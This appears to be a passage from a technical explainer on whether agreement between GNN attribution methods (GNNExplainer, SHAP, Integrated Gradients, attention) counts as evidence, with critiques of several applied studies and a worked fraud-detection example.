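| An explainer relies on the model's reaction to tiny, unfamiliar fragments | another explainer that deletes most of the graph | a test that deletes only a few edges at a time |

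The first row is easy to check by hand. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so saliency and Gradient × Input both give the input a score of zero, implying that it doesn't matter. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes the whole output to the input, giving it a score of 1.

Higgins and colleagues' synthetic tests suggest that saliency and Integrated Gradients also complement each other in practice. Saliency ranked a single driver gene first every time, while Integrated Gradients did so 70% of the time. For a hub and its neighbours, Integrated Gradients placed 0.93 of its attribution on the planted genes, compared with 0.77 for saliency. Because the methods have different strengths, a gene that both rank highly has passed two rather different tests.

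The earlier calculation shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose the artefact affects the first method as before but doesn't affect the second, which selects A with probability 0.8 if A mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. If both methods select A, the probability that A mattered is 0.86, compared with 0.61 when both share the artefact. Most of that support comes from the second method, which would give 0.80 alone.

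This is the strongest case for running more than one explainer, and it also explains why a direct test on the model is often the better second method. Deleting the selected edges and rerunning the model doesn't depend on the approximations that produced the selection.

### What disagreement shows

If only one of two equally reliable methods selects A, their evidence cancels and the probability returns to 0.5. If neither selects A, the probability falls to 0.06.

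The shared artefact doesn't change that last figure, because the artefact only adds A to the selection. When two explainers are both biased towards hubs, their both selecting a hub is weak evidence that it mattered, but their both omitting it is strong evidence that it didn't.

Disagreement between two attribution methods proves an error only when both estimate the same quantity with the same settings. Otherwise, it can reveal something about the model. If plain gradients and Integrated Gradients differ, the model's output may change nonlinearly between the baseline and the input. A difference between SHAP and GNNExplainer may mean that several inputs can substitute for one another.

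Disagreement is also useful because it shows where to test. If SHAP ranks an edge highly and GNNExplainer drops it, the analyst can delete that edge and see whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same, the analyst can delete the edge together with those GNNExplainer kept to see whether it was a backup for them.

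## Corroboration in applied studies of graph models

Applied researchers look for corroboration in four main ways. They run several explainers on one GNN, compare SHAP scores for a tabular model with GNNExplainer results for a graph model, compare an explainer's output with the model's attention weights, or compare an explanation with what experts know. A match supports a different conclusion in each case.

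| Comparison | What a match can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several explainers on one GNN | the explanation is accurate about that model, if the methods' errors are independent | whether the inputs matter outside the model |
| SHAP on a tabular model, GNNExplainer on a GNN | both models found the same pattern in the data | whether either explainer is accurate |
| An explainer and attention weights | the attention weights track the explainer's scores | whether either reflects what the model relied on |
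| An explainer and domain knowledge | the explanation is plausible | whether the model relied on those inputs |

### Several explainers on one graph model

Studies that combine Shapley values with GNNExplainer often use the two methods for different purposes. In Hieu's fraud detector, GNNExplainer draws a graph of at most 96 nodes around the case. Sampled Shapley values then show whether edges and node features raised or lowered the fraud score, which GNNExplainer's mask can't show. The Shapley values give an investigator more information, but they don't corroborate the mask because they answer a different question.

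The 2025 chemistry paper *Homogeneous catalyst graph neural network* presents a model that predicts how strongly a catalyst favours one mirror-image form of a molecule over the other. The paper uses GNNExplainer to rank the node features and Shapley sampling to score the atoms. Because the two methods score different things, their results can't corroborate each other.

Teja Urrutia and colleagues come closer to a real comparison by running two methods on the same GNNs for drug discovery: GNNExplainer and EdgeSHAPer, which estimates Shapley values for edges by sampling. They chose these two because both work on models that merge nodes into larger units, whereas Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer do not. That is a sound practical reason, but it doesn't ensure that one method would reveal the other's errors. EdgeSHAPer gives negative scores to edges that count against the prediction, while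 GNNExplainer tends to drop them, so a fair measure of overlap would use only the edges with positive EdgeSHAPer scores.

Before counting agreement as support, a researcher can check that each explainer beats a random choice on the model in question. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this for GNNExplainer and GNNShap, the Shapley method for edges, in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*. They tested HAN, an attention-based GNN for networks with several kinds of node, and HAN-GCN, a variant without attention between neighbours, on two bibliographic networks (ACM and DBLP) and a film network (IMDB). The table gives Fid+, the effect of removing the explanation, in percent. Each random mask covers the same kinds of input as the explainer to its left.

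| Data and model | GNNExplainer | Random edges and features | GNNShap | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, HAN | 2.6 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| ACM, HAN-GCN | 16.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 20.4 |
| DBLP, HAN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| DBLP, HAN-GCN | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| IMDB, HAN | 7.2 | 14.2 | 44.4 | 8.4 |
| IMDB, HAN-GCN | 5.2 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 6.2 |

GNNShap beat its random mask in all six settings, while GNNExplainer did not beat its own in any. Fid+ is a harsh test for GNNExplainer because GNNExplainer looks for a part of the graph that is sufficient for the prediction, rather than necessary. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the explanation, GNNExplainer beat random masks on all three HAN models but did worse than them on two of the three HAN-GCN models. On DBLP with HAN-GCN, it scored 71.6 out of 100 for preserving the prediction, compared with 93.2 for random masks.

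Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to the step that turns GNNExplainer's fractional weights into a yes-or-no selection. Whatever the cause, if GNNExplainer does no better than chance on a model, its agreement with GNNShap on that model would add almost no evidence.

### SHAP on a table, GNNExplainer on a graph

Explanations of a tabular model and a graph model can differ even if both explainers are perfect, because two accurate models can rely on different features.

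Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 tabular datasets to measure how often models that make the same prediction differ in their SHAP rankings of the features. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, a logistic regression, on each dataset. It compared the models' rankings only on test cases where all five predicted the same label, about 68% of the total. The Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

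Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features. If income depends on education and experience together, education can have a higher SHAP score in a tree model for someone with long experience. In a linear model, the SHAP score for education depends only on education.

The size of the gap is less certain. Two models can predict the same label with very different probabilities, and the linear models were slightly less accurate on average (79%, compared with 82% to 83%). The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the linear models, and these methods may fill in absent features differently.

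A further experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training. The correlation between two XGBoost models (a type of tree-based model) trained with different seeds was exactly 1.000, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the two seeds probably produced the same model. The result doesn't show that models of the same type generally agree.

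Neural networks are more relevant here because GNNs are neural networks. In a separate comparison, the average correlation between explanations was 0.55 for two neural networks and 0.51 for a neural network and a tree-based model. Retraining a network therefore changed the explanation almost as much as switching to a different type of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theory doesn't account for the variation among neural networks.

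On the study's census data, at least one of the top three features differed between XGBoost and logistic regression in 99.5% of 200 cases, but two random top-three lists drawn from 14 features would differ 99.7% of the time. The specific features are more informative. Marital status, relationship and occupation usually ranked highest for XGBoost, while education, sex and age did for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore get a different answer from each model.

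All these models were tabular, but Shaik and Sarmadi found similar variation among graph models of antibiotic resistance. They trained five GNNs that differed only in their random seeds and ran GNNExplainer on the same ten resistant genomes. On average, two models' lists of the top 50 genes had 24 in common. Two random lists of 50 from a genome of 1,720 genes would share only one or two on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but about half of each list still changed with the seed.

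A tabular model is unlikely to match a GNN better than another GNN does, so if SHAP on a tabular model and GNNExplainer on a GNN share only half of their top genes, that is not evidence against either explainer. A strong match suggests that the shared genes predict resistance in the data, since they were useful to two different models. Shaik and Sarmadi treat even the 19 genes that appeared in all five lists as hypotheses, not validated biomarkers.

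### An explainer and attention weights

Research on language models had already shown that attention weights, which are appealing as evidence because they come from inside the model, often disagree with established explainers. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the same is true of HAN.

HAN separates a network into views, each built from one type of connection, called a meta-path. In a film network, one view might link films that share an actor and another might link films that share a director. HAN computes a separate representation of each film from each view and combines them:

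$$h = \beta_1 h^{(1)} + \beta_2 h^{(2)}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are attention weights that add up to 1. Researchers often read them as the importance of the two meta-paths.

Jiang and colleagues trained each model with 100 random seeds. For each trained model, they recorded a meta-path's attention weight and share of the total gradient, averaged over the test cases. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two across the 100 trained models.

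| Model | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Attention and gradients were closely aligned on IMDB, but for HAN on DBLP their correlation was not statistically significant. HAN also has attention between neighbours within each view, which may partly determine which evidence the model uses. HAN-GCN lacks this neighbour-level attention, and its correlation on DBLP was much higher.

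The correlation is a limited measure of agreement because it shows whether attention and gradients rise and fall together from one trained model to the next, not whether they favour the same meta-path. If attention gives a path 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three models while the gradient gives it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is perfect, but the two disagree in every model about which path matters more. If both always give a path about 0.9, they agree, but small random differences can produce a correlation near zero.

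The two scores also share part of their calculation. Because HAN multiplies $h^{(1)}$ by $\beta_1$, the gradient through the first view contains $\beta_1$ as a factor. A larger attention weight therefore tends to produce a larger gradient score, whether or not attention measures importance well. Jiang and colleagues say that their measure shows "consistency, not necessarily correctness".

They also changed the attention weights directly and measured the model's performance. On ACM and DBLP, putting all the weight on the better meta-path nearly matched the original model, while putting it all on the other path did much worse. On IMDB, HAN-GCN had put nearly all its weight on one path, but equal weights performed better. This setting also had the highest correlation, 0.96. Attention and gradients may both have correctly described a model that relied on one path, but a researcher would be wrong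 to conclude that the other path held no useful information.

Other studies compare explanations by eye. In *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection*, Hazra and Ghosh (2025) trained a GNN on 19-electrode EEG recordings. It separated people with depression from healthy people with 97.5% accuracy on one dataset and 91.4% on another. They averaged GNNExplainer's masks over each group and compared them with the averaged attention weights. They concluded that the attention patterns "corroborate the edge-saliency findings", but reported no agreement score, chance baseline or test on the model.

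### An explainer and domain knowledge

Hazra and Ghosh also found that their explanations fit the clinical literature, which describes altered frontal activity in depression. A description this broad is easy to match by chance. Seven of the 19 electrodes are frontal, so 105 of the 171 possible pairs (61%) include at least one frontal electrode.

Hazra and Ghosh also wrongly treat lower mask weights in the depressed group as a sign of weaker connections. GNNExplainer searches for edges that support the predicted class, which is usually "healthy" in one group and "depressed" in the other. A lower average weight in the depressed group therefore means that the edge was less useful for predicting depression, not that the connection was weaker in patients' brains. Hazra and Ghosh could have compared the measured strength of the connections between the groups directly, since it is part of the model's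 input.

Biological knowledge helps researchers decide which findings to test in the laboratory, but a match with the literature is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model.

### Four explainers on known signals

Higgins and colleagues tested saliency, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation on planted signals, then used known cancer genes to judge the same methods on real data.

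Each synthetic graph had 8 to 12 nodes and one of four kinds of signal. In the "needle" graphs, one node determined the label. In the hub graphs, the signal was moderate in a central node and stronger in its neighbours. In the pathway graphs, five connected nodes rose or fell together. In the cascade graphs, the signal grew along a chain of five nodes. The table gives the share of each explainer's total attribution that fell on the signal nodes, averaged over 20 test graphs. The last column gives the share that would fall on them if all nodes had equal scores.

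| Signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | Relevance propagation | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | depends on the number of neighbours |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

GNNExplainer's scores for the pathway and cascade signals were only slightly better than giving every node the same score. However, its top-ranked node was a signal node in every pathway graph and in 95% of the cascade graphs. This fits a method designed to find a sufficient part of the graph, because one node can reveal the label when all five change together. Higgins and colleagues also counted how often the top five nodes included at least one signal node. That measure is not very informative for these two signals, since five random nodes out of 12 would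 include one 97% of the time.

In a second experiment, Higgins and colleagues compared versions of relevance propagation on the needle task, using a model that was 80% accurate instead of 100%. The version used in the table above put 0.16 of its attribution on the signal node, compared with 0.65 with the fully accurate model, and ranked that node first in 27% of cases instead of 70%. An explainer's benchmark score on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

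### The breast cancer network

For the real data, Higgins and colleagues trained a GNN to distinguish 1,109 breast cancer samples from 113 normal tissue samples. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 89.7%. They then looked at four well-known cancer genes, BRCA1, ESR1, MYC and TP53, each a hub with hundreds of neighbours in the protein network. For each hub, they divided the average attribution of the gene and its neighbours by the average for all other genes. A ratio above 1 means that the explainer gives higher attributions, on average, to the hub and its neighbours than to other genes.

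| Explainer | BRCA1 | ESR1 | MYC | TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Saliency | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer failed to recover the hubs, but another of their measures complicates this conclusion. They calculated the probability that a random gene from a hub's neighbourhood would outrank a random gene from outside it. This was about 0.35 for GNNExplainer, 0.26 to 0.29 for Integrated Gradients, and above 0.5 only for saliency. Integrated Gradients gave very high scores to a few genes near each hub but ranked most of the other nearby genes low, so it did best on the first measure and worst on the second.

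Neither measure shows which explainer was faithful. Cancer changes the activity of many genes, so the model could have distinguished the samples without using these hubs. In that case, the low weights GNNExplainer gave them would have been correct. A direct test of faithfulness would have been to reset each explainer's top genes to values typical of normal tissue and rerun the model.

Higgins and colleagues also describe an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern, in which Integrated Gradients scored each of the four cancer genes at zero, their immediate neighbours highest on average, and more distant genes lower. They suggest that the useful signal lies around a hub rather than in it.

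The zeros may have a simpler cause, which is that the model's input for those genes was zero, perhaps because measurements were missing. When a gene's input is zero, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give it a score of zero, and changing GNNExplainer's mask for it has no effect on the model's output. Saliency could still give it a positive score, as it did for ESR1 and TP53. Checking the four genes' input values would show whether this is the cause.

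### A consensus ranking judged on the genes that shaped it

Higgins and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for finding other hubs. For each gene, the score compares the average attribution one and two steps away with the average at three or more steps:

$$\text{hub score} = \frac{\text{mean}(1\text{ step}) + \text{mean}(2\text{ steps})}{2 \cdot \text{mean}(3\text{ or more steps})}$$

They then combined the explainers by converting each method's attributions to percentile ranks and averaging the ranks, with weights of 1 each for Integrated Gradients and saliency and 0.5 for relevance propagation, and recalculated the hub score. The table shows where each method ranked the four genes among about 11,000 candidates.

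| Gene | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | Relevance propagation | GNNExplainer | Consensus | Tuned consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 1,176 | 1,253 | 8,611 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 3,007 | 5,479 | 8,948 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 2,899 | 1,136 | 6,714 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 4,263 | 3,291 | 7,718 | 151 | 54 |

The first consensus raised BRCA1 from the 91.8th percentile under Integrated Gradients to the 98.7th, but lowered ESR1 from the 99.8th to the 99.4th and MYC from the 99.8th to the 98.6th. The consensus doesn't show that the explainers agreed, because it ranked BRCA1 149th when no single method had ranked the gene higher than 900th.

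Higgins and colleagues designed and tested the score on the same four genes. They based the formula on the pattern they had seen near these genes, and chose the first weights according to how each explainer had performed on them. A search then produced the tuned weights of 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.31 for saliency and zero for the other two. They don't state what the search optimised, and they set no genes aside for testing. With three weights free to vary and only four genes to judge by, a good result is weak evidence that the score would find other cancer genes. Tuning the weights on three genes and testing the score on the fourth, or testing it on a new list of cancer genes, would be more convincing.

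The consensus may also favour genes simply because they have many links. According to Higgins and colleagues, the consensus greatly reduces this bias, because the number of links explains 2.3% of the variance in its score, compared with 19.6% for Integrated Gradients. These percentages come from a linear fit, which works poorly when a few scores are enormous (TP53 scored 983 and BRCA1 28). The Spearman correlation between score and number of links was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, 0.69 for the first consensus and 0.79 for the tuned one. These correlations matter more because the purpose is to rank genes, and they show little or no improvement.

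The consensus did give more biologically plausible results. Among each method's top 100 genes, Integrated Gradients favoured protein production, saliency favoured signalling between nerve cells, and GNNExplainer favoured smell receptors. The consensus favoured immune signalling and pathways with an established role in breast cancer. But well-connected genes often belong to well-studied signalling pathways, so picking the 100 genes with the most links might give a similar result. Higgins and colleagues call for comparisons with equally well-connected genes, tests of the model's sensitivity and independent biological validation before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

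### A worked protocol for one prediction

This example shows how to check a match between two explainers on a single prediction. A GNN gives a bank account a 0.90 probability of fraud, and 20 edges can affect that prediction. Unknown to the analyst, the model's logit is −0.7 plus the contributions of four edges: +1.6 from a, +1.4 from b, +1.2 from c and −1.3 from d. The other 16 edges contribute nothing.

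Before running anything, the analyst writes down the model, the output (the logit for fraud), the edges to score and the removal rule. This model sums messages, so deleting an edge and blocking its message have the same effect. The analyst also decides in advance to compare the top four edges, ignoring signs, and to test whether the fraud prediction depends on the edges both explainers select.

The analyst runs GNNShap and GNNExplainer ten times each and ranks the edges by their average scores. GNNShap selects edges a, b, c and d every time. GNNExplainer always selects a, b and c, but its fourth edge changes from run to run, and edge e ranks fourth by average score.

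The explainers share three of their four edges. To measure chance agreement, the analyst can compare this overlap with that of random sets. Two random sets of four from 20 edges would share at least three only 1.3% of the time. If either explainer could return only connected subgraphs, the analyst would draw the random sets under the same restriction.

**Intervene on the model.** The analyst then changes the graph and reruns the model.

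| Change | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Delete a, b and c | 0.12 |
| Delete three random edges (average) | 0.82 |
| Delete only a, only b or only c | 0.65, 0.69 or 0.73 |
| Keep only a, b and c | 0.97 |
| Delete d | 0.97 |
| Delete e | 0.90 |

Deleting the three shared edges reverses the prediction, and deleting three random edges usually does not. The model therefore relied on a, b and c together, although it would still predict fraud if only one of them were deleted. The test that keeps only these three edges is weaker evidence, because it removes 17 of the 20 edges and may leave a graph unlike any in the training data.

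The interventions also show why the two methods disagree. Edge d counts against fraud, so GNNShap gives it a negative score and GNNExplainer leaves it out. Edge e has no effect, and GNNExplainer includes it only because the analyst asked for four edges when just three supported the prediction.

The analyst reports the unstable fourth edge and the result for e along with the successful test. If deleting a, b and c had left the probability at 0.88, the analyst would report that the explainers agreed but the intervention didn't support them. The analyst could then look for backup edges by deleting other edges along with these three.

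The report also needs to state how many predictions the analyst examined, because showing only one close match can make a coincidence look like corroboration. If the explainers' choices were random, there would still be a 74% chance of finding at least one match this close among 100 predictions.

When a claim covers many predictions, the analyst can also measure how much the result depends on which cases were explained. *KG-bench*, a 2026 benchmark for finding new uses for existing drugs, resamples its explained drug–disease pairs 1,000 times to give a 95% confidence interval for the importance of each node type. The analyst still needs repeated runs on the same case to measure how much a single explanation varies.

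A fraud investigator can then judge whether the accounts linked by a, b and c look suspicious. The analyst records that judgement separately, as evidence about the accounts rather than about the explanation's faithfulness.
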